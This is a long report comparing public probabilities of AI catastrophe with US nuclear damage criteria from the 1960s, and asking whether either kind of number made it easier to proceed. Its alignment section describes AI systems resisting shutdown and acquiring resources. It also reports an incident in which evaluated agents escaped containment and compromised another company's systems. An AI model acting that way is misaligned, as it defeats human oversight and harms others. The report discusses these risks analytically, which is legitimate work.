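# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe make it easier to proceed, as nuclear damage figures did?

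## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience in Washington that there was a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic publicizes such dangers while continuing to build the technology. Four months later, in an essay previewed by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned of damage on the scale of a whole civilization.

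In the 1960s the Systems Analysis office of the US Department of Defense worked with a figure of similar size. It considered American nuclear forces sufficient if they could destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and it helped to size the missile force on that basis. Two of its former staff later called the figure a judgment that the Secretary of Defense made and the president and Congress accepted, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book.

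Both figures are about 25 percent by coincidence. The case for comparing them would be just as strong or as weak if the planners had chosen 40 percent and Amodei had said 5. Amodei's number is the probability of an outcome, without specifying how bad that outcome would be. The Pentagon's number measures damage, meaning how many people the weapons must be able to kill if there is a war, however likely that war is. Amodei was also estimating something he hopes to avoid, whereas the planners were setting a requirement that their forces had to meet.

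The comparison is therefore about how people use the numbers. The claim is that putting a number on a terrible possibility makes the possibility easier to work with, which makes it easier to go ahead. This could be true of the nuclear planners but not the AI companies, or the reverse.

A stated probability is a number someone gives in public for the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. People in the field often call it p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes clear that there is no standard method for calculating one, so each number is a personal judgment. Catastrophe can mean anything from a lasting loss of human control to extinction. The nuclear planners' figure was a damage criterion, the level of destruction they required their forces to be able to inflict. It was part of the policy of assured destruction, under which the United States would remain able to destroy a set share of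 Soviet people and industry after absorbing a first strike.

Readers can easily mistake a stated probability of catastrophe for an acceptable probability or a limit. An acceptable probability is the highest chance of a bad event that a planner or regulator is willing to allow. A limit is a number fixed in advance above which an activity must stop. A chief executive who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent has not said what he would do if his estimate rose to 30 percent.

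### How AI might cause a catastrophe

Most of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, builds the argument from three claims: a machine could far surpass humans in the abilities that matter for taking control of the world; people could build such a machine fairly soon; and unless they take care to align it, it may develop goals quite different from theirs and put those goals ahead of human welfare.

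An AI with strange goals could be dangerous without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources. A capable enough system would therefore tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources whatever its goal, and people who wanted to switch it off would be an obstacle. It could act through the internet, or persuade or hire people to act for it, without needing a robot body. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and about the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research until people can no longer follow what is happening.

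In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and Goldstein reduce the case for AI catastrophe to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each "survival story" describes a way that could happen. A stated probability of extinction is then an estimate of how likely it is that every survival story fails. Many stated probabilities also include the risk of people using powerful AI as a weapon, the other broad danger in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

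Parts of this chain have already happened. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems. The incident is good evidence that agents can escape human control for a time, but much weaker evidence about whether any system would, or could, remain outside it permanently.

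### What the nuclear planners had to decide

In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for fiscal years 1968 to 1972, McNamara gave those forces two purposes: to deter an attack and, if deterrence failed, to limit the damage to the United States and its allies. Assured destruction served the first purpose. He called the second "damage limiting", which included both striking the enemy's weapons and defending against those that got through.

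McNamara described three ways to combine the two. The country could pay for assured destruction alone. It could add a light defence that would help against some Soviet attacks and against the small force China might have in the 1970s. Or it could try to keep American deaths very low even against the heaviest Soviet attack, an aim he rejected as very expensive and probably infeasible. The choice was then about which weapons to buy, and his recommendations included 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 31 submarines armed with the Poseidon missile.

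Every additional missile cost money, and there was no natural limit on how much destructive power a country could seek, so the damage criterion defined how much was enough. It did not include an estimate of how likely war was. The planners wanted the Soviet leadership to be certain that they could carry out the destruction it described, though they did not want to do so.

### Putting probability and damage together

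Expected value is the usual way to combine how likely something is with how much it matters. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … 

Häggström gives the example of an AI model whose release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000. This weighted average is useful for comparing the risk with others, but 8,000 deaths is not one of the possible outcomes.

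Häggström is reluctant to judge by that calculation alone, because decision theorists still dispute what to do when an enormous loss has a tiny probability. The dispute matters little for a figure like Amodei's because, as Price (2023) remarks in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

Each of the two opening numbers lacks part of the formula. Amodei's 25 percent is a *p*, but we can't calculate an expected loss from it without a *v*, which depends on whether "really, really badly" means extinction or something less. The planners' figure is closer to a *v*, and calculating expected deaths would require the probability of war as well. In both cases, deciding whether to go ahead also requires the value of the good outcomes. The result depends on whose lives we count. On a person-affecting view, we count only effects on people who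 exist, or will exist whatever we choose, so we leave out the loss of all the generations that extinction would prevent.

### What "normalizing" can mean

Critics of stated probabilities usually say that they normalize catastrophe. In discussions of risk, the word gets much of its force from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and at liftoff it was 36°F. Vaughan said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers", but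 in the archives she found people who had followed their organization's procedures.

Vaughan called what she found the normalization of deviance. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more of them, until flying with damaged O-rings became routine. In *System Effects*, she explains why competent engineers did not see where this was leading. After a flight with damage, the next would have little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst anomalies arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Other anomalies occurred so often that they looked like predicted behavior. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was safe to fly.

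Normalization in a wider sense is the process by which people come to treat a risk they once saw as intolerable as an ordinary part of the work. The wider sense is needed here because Vaughan's own doesn't fit stated probabilities well, since the engineers and managers she studied thought they were safe. Price recalls that NASA's management gave 1 in 100,000 as its target for the risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. The official number was reassuring because it was so small, but a 25 percent risk is too large to reassure anyone in that way. An executive who states such a risk and proceeds looks, at first sight, more like what sociologists call an amoral calculator, who weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a safety norm and goes ahead if the benefits are larger. Vaughan developed her account as an alternative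 to the amoral calculator explanation.

Barkett and colleagues also keep the two apart. They argue that AI laboratories show the conditions for drift: commercial pressure and a habit of taking each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe. They also grant that "consistency is not proof", and that people in AI talk about the dangers far more than NASA did at a comparable stage. Their case is based on releases that went well and on how companies organize themselves, so it does not directly support the idea that stating a probability changes anything.

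That idea can take three forms, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A stated probability may serve as permission when someone compares it with the highest risk they are willing to accept, finds it lower, and proceeds for that reason. This requires a maximum acceptable probability, whether or not they state it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers such a limit, namely how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. It also notes that industry leaders mention figures of about 10 to 25 percent and stay on course, but this doesn't show that they continue because of those figures.

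Repeating such probabilities may dull alarm, but the evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the result as an online panic. Prominent figures had been giving similar numbers for years, so repetition had not left the public numb. Inside the laboratories such figures were ordinary talk, perhaps because repetition had dulled alarm there. But researchers may instead have always used "10 percent" as shorthand for deep uncertainty, as Axios suggests some do, and never found the figure as shocking as outsiders did.

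Or the number may move the debate from whether to proceed to how to proceed. People arguing over whether the risk is 10 or 25 percent, and over how to lower it, may have stopped asking whether anyone should build AI at all. McNamara's memorandum fits this pattern. He wrote that the country "must and will maintain" the forces for assured destruction, and all three of his options included it, leaving only the amount of defence open. But a budget memorandum would probably read that way even without a damage criterion. In September 2026, attention to extinction odds seems to have had the opposite effect, with many people asking why companies were building the technology at all. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

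### The case against nuclear analogies

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack give a general warning about comparing AI to nuclear weapons in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024; also on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, CISAC). They were criticizing a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risks repeating the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. They prefer nuclear winter as a model because they think AI is more likely to disrupt global systems through uncertain and complicated chains of effects.

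Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's objection concerns the effects of AI and nuclear weapons, but a comparison of how people use numbers can hold even if those effects differ. The objection still partly applies, because Amodei paired his 25 percent with a 75 percent chance that things go "really, really well", which leaves no probability for the mixed and gradual outcomes they have in mind.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. They note that private companies lead AI development, and that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models while governments built two. This matters for the numbers because the damage criterion was government policy, whereas a stated probability is usually one person's opinion, which nobody has to act on.

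In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) is more hopeful about such analogies. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that a comparison can be useful even where the two domains differ, for instance as a warning of what will not work. She sorts the works into four areas: the early control of new technologies, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She has no category for how planners' figures affected their willingness to proceed, so the evidence has to come from separate studies of nuclear planning, of risk and of AI.

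This report first explains what the AI numbers mean and what nuclear planners used their death figures for. It then covers the acceptable probabilities that nuclear officials set in some settings, which are more like p(doom) than any damage criterion is. After comparing all three, it considers whether a number ever made proceeding easier. Next it covers the reasons for accepting the risk, which are the promised benefits and the claim that a company's marginal risk, the change in total risk caused by its taking part rather than staying out, is small or even negative. It then discusses consent, because much of the danger is imposed risk, which people bear without having chosen it. Before giving a verdict, it considers which outcomes anyone could undo.

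## Establishing what a stated probability of AI catastrophe refers to

Two people who both put p(doom) at 20 percent may mean different things by it. One may mean human extinction by 2035, assuming that companies soon build superintelligence. The other may mean a lasting loss of human control at some point this century, allowing for the chance that companies never build it. Before comparing such a number with another one, or with a nuclear planner's, it helps to ask which event the speaker means, by when, on what condition and on what evidence. It also helps to ask what the speaker did next, because that is often the best sign of what action they think the number justifies.

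Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a figure in 2011 that sounds careless but is more precise than most of the later ones. He put the probability of human extinction "within a year of something like human-level AI" at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The quotation appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Legg named the event, extinction. His deadline runs from the arrival of human-level AI, whenever that is, and his number does not apply at all if nobody builds such AI. Turning it into an overall probability takes one more step:

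P(extinction by this route) = P(human-level AI) × P(extinction within a year, given human-level AI)

Someone who gives human-level AI an 80 percent chance of being built this century, and accepts Legg's range, gets an overall risk of between 4 and 40 percent. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous the technology would be but have very different values of p(doom), because they disagree about how likely it is to be built.

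Stating a condition can also be useful without a number. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently. In the post, which Axios quoted, he added that "most people could die" if that happened. His statement can't go into an expected-value calculation, but it identifies what would have to change for the danger to fall.

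### What Amodei's figures cover

Dario Amodei has given a figure for the risk from AI at least four times, in different words. At a Fortune conference in July 2023, a journalist asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. He guessed that things would go really well, but with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He had just listed the dangers in the order they might come: bias and misinformation, then people using better models to do serious harm, and finally systems too autonomous to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the last group, so "this will go wrong" could refer to that or to any of the lesser dangers he had listed.

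He was more specific on a podcast the same year, giving a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Those words exclude ordinary harms, however serious, but include a collapse with many survivors. He said this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology "is developed and everything goes fine". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, so he seems to have assumed that somebody will develop the technology.

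In September 2025, Amodei gave a figure of 25 percent, which journalists have read in at least three ways. Jim VandeHei of Axios had asked for his p(doom), which Axios explained to readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei replied that he hated the term, and gave the 25 percent for things going "really, really badly". In a separate column, Axios took his usual range as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached the figure to job losses and security risks. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described a "society-ending disaster" that misuse or runaway systems could cause.

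The job-loss reading is probably a mistake. According to Axios (2025), Amodei said at the same event that AI was displacing workers at an accelerating rate and that selling advanced chips to China could prove a disastrous decision. But none of these reports quotes him as counting jobs or national security in the 25 percent. It would also be odd to warn that displacement was already accelerating while giving a 75 percent chance that it wouldn't happen. His words don't support limiting the figure to extinction either, since he rejected the term that means extinction to many people and chose vaguer words. The most natural reading is the one from the podcast, a civilization-scale disaster with extinction as the worst case.

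Dario Amodei's June 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang fits that reading. According to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse" and said that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. The figure came up less than a minute after Chang asked whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes him agreeing that nobody would board a plane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. He said that "25% is too high" and that the goal was to make it much lower, but he did not say what probability would be acceptable.

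Amodei's range has hardly moved in three years, during which AI systems went from writing short passages of code to breaking into other companies' computers. Good and bad news may have cancelled out. Or the range may never have been sensitive to news, and may be closer to a way of saying "a serious risk, but not the most likely outcome". Amodei does think people can change the probability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

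### What Coxon and Hubinger said

In a statement that drew much attention in September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. His statement gives an event and a deadline but no probability, since "could" is compatible with one chance in a thousand or one in two.

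Evan Hubinger gave the figure of over 10 percent for extinction within a decade. In the same reply to Coxon, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, gave no number but wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

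Others soon mixed the statements up. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the host seemed to credit Coxon with the "roughly 10 percent" moments after his guest had correctly attributed it to one of Anthropic's top scientists. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which was close to Coxon's date but about six years before Hubinger's actual deadline.

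Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left the AI industry and Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake but thought it inadequate given the pressure the researchers worked under. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he had just published an essay on pacing AI development which said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". We therefore can't infer much about what people will do from their estimates of the risk.

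### The public record

The table answers the same questions for the best-known figures. The entries for Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Geoffrey Hinton come from Axios. Amodei, Musk and Pichai run companies that build AI, and Legg and Hubinger work for such companies. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023. Coxon has left Anthropic.

| Speaker | Figure | Which event | By when | On what condition | On what evidence | What the speaker did next |
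|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of human-level AI | Someone builds human-level AI | None quoted | Stayed at DeepMind |
| Amodei, July 2023 | 10–20% | "This will go wrong" | No date | None stated | None quoted | Kept building AI |
| Amodei, 2023 podcast | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | No date | Seems to assume that AI is developed | None quoted | Kept building AI |
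| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | None stated | None quoted | Asked for government power to block unsafe models |
| Amodei, June 2026 | 10–25% | Civilizational collapse | No date in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary | Proposed pacing AI without halting training |
| Musk, 2025 | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | No date reported | None reported | None reported | Kept building AI |
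| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | No date reported | None reported | Calls such estimates "gut feeling" | Kept warning, from outside the companies |
| Pichai, 2025 | None: "pretty high" | P(doom) scenarios | No date | Before counting humanity's response | None quoted | Kept building AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated | Points to the lack of an alignment plan | Stayed at Anthropic |

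Amodei asked for government power in June 2026, arguing that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September he was telling CBS "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

Only Legg and Hubinger gave both a clear event and a deadline, and neither of them runs a company. Six speakers are too few to prove anything, and people often speak loosely in live interviews. But Coxon claimed that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he and Marks are right, the executives' vagueness does not come from a lack of worry. Anthropic was blunter with its investors. According to Fortune, the risk factors it disclosed before selling shares to the public included the end of humanity. However, a company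 can list a risk factor without giving its probability.

Pichai gave no number, but he called the underlying risk "pretty high" and said he was optimistic because he expects humanity to rally as the risk grows. His answer distinguishes the chance of catastrophe if people carry on as they are from the chance after they respond. Somebody could put the first at 50 percent and the second at 5. Amodei does not make clear which of the two his figures refer to, and a drop from 25 to 10 percent could come from safer AI or from more faith in governments.

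Axios gives Musk's figure as up to 20 percent, while Shendruk's table gives 10 to 30 percent. He has spoken more about his attitude to the number than about the number itself. In July 2025 he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome and would at least like to be alive to see it.

### Converting a figure to a yearly rate

A probability with a deadline can become a yearly rate, which makes it possible to compare figures with different deadlines. If *P* is the probability of the event within *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, then

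yearly rate = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

Hubinger's figure is at least 10 percent in ten years. At 10 percent, the chance of getting through the decade is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 percent. This is slightly more than the 1 percent you get by dividing by ten, because people face each later year's risk only if they survived the earlier ones.

Amodei's 25 percent has no deadline, so it has no single yearly rate. The rate would be about 2.8 percent over ten years, 0.95 percent over thirty years, and 0.4 percent over the 75 years to 2100. The yearly risk could therefore be nearly three times Hubinger's or less than half of it. Shendruk's slip about 2030 matters for the same reason, because putting Hubinger's 10 percent into four years raises the yearly rate to about 2.6 percent.

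The conversion also allows a comparison with ordinary engineering. According to If Anyone Builds It, bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, or about 1 in 5 million a year. Hubinger's rate is roughly 50,000 times higher, for an event that would kill everyone instead of the people on one bridge. But the bridge figure is a target for something engineers know how to build, while Hubinger's is an estimate of the danger of something nobody has built yet.

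For the same reason, the 1.05 percent is not a forecast for 2027. The danger Hubinger had in mind comes mainly from superintelligence, so most of the risk would fall in the years after it arrives. If the first five years of the decade carried no risk, each of the remaining five would have to carry about 2.1 percent to reach the same total.

### How the leaders compare with other forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise on this subject in late 2022. It asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting how likely various threats to humanity were, including extinction caused by AI by 2100. According to Shendruk's summary, the highest median for AI extinction was 4.75 percent, from specialists in existential risk generally. Spread over 78 years, that is about 0.06 percent a year, or roughly a seventeenth of Hubinger's rate. Amodei's figure is less comparable because it includes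 disasters that people survive.

Individual answers varied widely around the median, from zero to about 75 percent in nearly every group. Prominent people outside the survey are even further apart. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, according to Axios. A former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team gave only a broad range, more than 10 and less than 90 percent.

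Shendruk wrote in September 2026 that nothing since had matched the 2022 exercise in scale. The participants answered before GPT-4 existed and long before AI agents broke out of a test, so their medians are a poor guide to what the same people would answer today. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The report appeared some months before the July incident. Its conclusion does not conflict with Hubinger's estimate, which depends on systems companies have not yet built.

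Stated probabilities also depend on who answers. People who already fear extinction are more likely to specialize in it and to join a company known for taking it seriously, such as Anthropic. Coxon moved there from OpenAI for that reason. A high figure from Anthropic's staff is good evidence of what they believe, but not of the average opinion among people who understand AI. AI researchers' technical knowledge may not help them much with forecasting, either. Shendruk quotes a survey of thousands of them that found signs that its respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

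### Whether the estimates mean anything

Shendruk argues that the estimates have no data behind them, a more basic problem than their disagreement. Rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a hundred years of flights, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. Without one, she says, a better method would not help, and averaging many guesses only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". In her view, the public believes a figure like Hubinger's because of who he is. She also suspects that attention to such figures serves the industry by distracting people from present harms, of which the AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 examples.

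Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's title will assume it is an expert estimate in the usual sense. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but Hubinger has nothing similar. Gold, a software engineer, doesn't mind people putting probabilities on their uncertain beliefs to compare and update them, but he objects to announcing the result to a public that takes it for a finding. He thinks people should warn about AI without giving a number.

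Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made this argument about government two years earlier, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They pointed out that governments must choose which dangers to prepare for, and do not worry much about alien invasions. In their view, forecasters of AI extinction had no special knowledge or evidence that made their hunches better than anyone else's.

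These critics are right about where the numbers come from, and nearly everyone who supplies them seems to agree. Hinton told CNN that anybody giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". But the lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is lower. If Anyone Builds It also calls the numbers guesses, but says they are probably too low. It compares them to a first-time bridge builder's promise that there is "maybe a 20 percent chance" of running into obstacles, when experience with large projects would suggest far more.

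Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. But as she half concedes in an aside, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. The record would look the same whether such predictions were foolish or merely early, so it provides very little evidence about AI.

Gold's advice also has a problem, which is that people may supply the missing number themselves. Coxon followed the advice by giving a warning without a number, and within a day a national broadcaster had apparently supplied one for him. Listeners who hear that something "could kill us all" must still decide whether that means one chance in a million or one in three, and they will use whatever figure is available. Hubinger might have answered more of Gold's complaint by explaining how he reached 10 percent. His remark that Anthropic has no plan for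 aligning superintelligence was arguably the more informative part of his post, because it concerns his own field and other researchers can check it.

Anyone who has to act on a risk must estimate it, even if only in their head. Governments that ignore alien invasions have in effect judged them very unlikely, without getting that judgment from a dataset. Deciding whether to ignore AI extinction or prepare for it requires a similar judgment.

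Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, shows how far a rough estimate can go. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He was not convinced that the danger was large; he joined because he did not know how worried he should be, and the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people thinking about it. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, he wrote, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million:

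0.001 × about 8.2 billion people ≈ 8.2 million

This calculation uses the change in the probability of catastrophe, not the total risk. If 0.1 means percentage points, the answer is the same whether the total risk is 5 percent or 25 percent, which avoids much of the argument over p(doom). Shendruk's objection still applies, because nobody has measured how much an institute of mathematicians would reduce the risk, and the 0.1 percent is an illustration. However, Gowers was deciding how some mathematicians might spend their time, and if the figure is far too high, they lose a few years of other work.

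A bad estimate matters much more when a company is deciding whether to build superintelligence than when someone is arguing for safety research. Anyone who thinks the risk is not negligible has reason enough to support the research, so a guess of 10 percent works as well as a guess of 25 percent. But a company can justify taking the risk only if it is confident that the probability is not really 60 percent, and a gut feeling cannot provide that confidence.

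## Establishing what nuclear death figures were used for

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Systems Analysis office, and K. Wayne Smith, who worked there, published the arithmetic behind the Pentagon's figure of 20 to 25 percent in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), as the State Department recounts. They calculated the damage the United States could do after a Soviet first strike. A hundred warheads that reached their targets, each equivalent to one megaton (a million tons of TNT), would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry.

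### What the second hundred warheads add

If 37 million people are 15 percent of the population, the total is about 247 million, and 21 percent is about 52 million. We can then separate the two batches:

| Warheads | People killed | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 37 million | 15 percent | 59 percent |
| Second 100 | About 15 million more | 6 points more | 13 points more |

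The second hundred warheads would kill about two-fifths as many people as the first and destroy less than a quarter as much industry, because the first hundred would already have hit the largest cities. Further warheads would add even less damage. In December 1964 McNamara sent President Johnson a Department of Defense memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, which extended the calculation to 1,600 warheads. Going from 400 to 800 would kill only about ten percent more of the population and destroy three percent more of industry. Beyond about 850, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

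The first hundred warheads meet the requirement to destroy 50 percent of industry. Only the requirement for deaths takes more, and 200 warheads meet its lower end.

A theory of deterrence would instead start with the losses that Soviet leaders would risk for what they hoped to gain by attacking. Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), they asked whether the threat of "small damage", say 10 million Russian dead, would be enough to deter an attack. If it was, the United States needed fewer than 30 warheads on target, going by the average number of deaths per warhead for the first hundred. If Soviet leaders would have accepted 60 million dead, even 200 warheads were too few.

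McNamara wrote in the 1964 memorandum that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter, but that it seemed reasonable to assume that a loss of 25 percent of the population and over two-thirds of industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". The calculations that follow estimate what each extra warhead would destroy. They give a clear reason not to buy 1,600 warheads, but they don't support the claim that a 20 percent loss would deter when a 10 percent loss would not.

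Falling returns, however, did not settle how many missiles to build, because someone still had to decide when killing or saving a few million more people was no longer worth the money. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, W. Y. Smith, an Air Force officer on the White House staff, made this objection in 1963 to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. Pentagon estimates implied that, after an American first strike, adding 450 missiles to the planned 950 would save some 45 million more American and West European lives. The added missiles would cost about $2.7 billion, or roughly $62 a life. Smith pointed out that as long as a life is worth more than $62, building missiles is still "profitable", however fast the returns are falling. He wondered whether pricing lives that way was absurd, but thought the Pentagon's method inevitably led to it.

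### How the percentages changed

McNamara's department gave several versions of the criterion in five years, and one of the best-known figures was not a requirement at all.

| Date | Soviet people | Soviet industry | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30 percent (68 million) | 50 percent | The requirement, together with 150 cities and the government and military controls |
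| December 1964 | 25 percent (55 million) | More than two-thirds | Damage that would end the Soviet Union as a national society |
| November 1965 | No precise level | No precise level | McNamara wrote that "we cannot and need not" be precise |
| September 1967 | Over one-third | One-half | What 400 delivered weapons would do |
| January 1968 | 20 to 25 percent | 50 percent | The requirement, as Enthoven and Smith also give it |

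The 1963 figures come from budget director Kermit Gordon's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963). The refusal to be precise is in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), although McNamara used 400 delivered one-megaton warheads there as the standard for calculating costs. In *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a public speech, McNamara said what 400 weapons would do to the Soviet Union. His "over one-third" only described what his forces could do, so anyone who reads it as the criterion will wrongly think that he lowered the criterion sharply the next year.

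Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), by the analyst Michael Krepon, describes a small downward adjustment from an initial 25 to 30 percent of people and two-thirds of industry. That is about right for people, but the figure for industry rose before it fell, and part of the fall may be due to a new definition. In 1964 the department calculated that 400 warheads would destroy almost three-quarters of Soviet industry. The following year it stopped giving special weight to war industries, which were easy to destroy because they were concentrated in a few places. By 1967 McNamara estimated that the same 400 warheads would destroy one-half. If he had kept the requirement at two-thirds, his own standard force would not have met it. Even then the estimates did not settle. Enthoven and Smith's 59 percent for only 100 warheads is higher than McNamara's one-half for 400.

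None of these changes came with new evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. The percentages changed with the definitions and with the forces McNamara already had or planned, even though they look like measurements.

### Where the 1,000 missiles came from

In August 1963 a Pentagon draft proposed 1,200 Minuteman missiles. It estimated that, even if most things went wrong for the United States, these and its other forces would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry. By November the requirement was 30 and 50 percent, suspiciously close to that estimate. New estimates then showed that 1,000 missiles would do the same damage, but the plan still called for 1,200.

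Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, reviewed the August draft in comments that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. He thought that small changes of emphasis would have justified 950 missiles just as well. Under the expected conditions, the larger force would kill 71 percent of the Soviet population and the smaller one 68 percent. The case for the extra 250 missiles rested on the pessimistic conditions, which combined six separate pieces of bad luck. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, Kaysen calculated, the chance of all six together was

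(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

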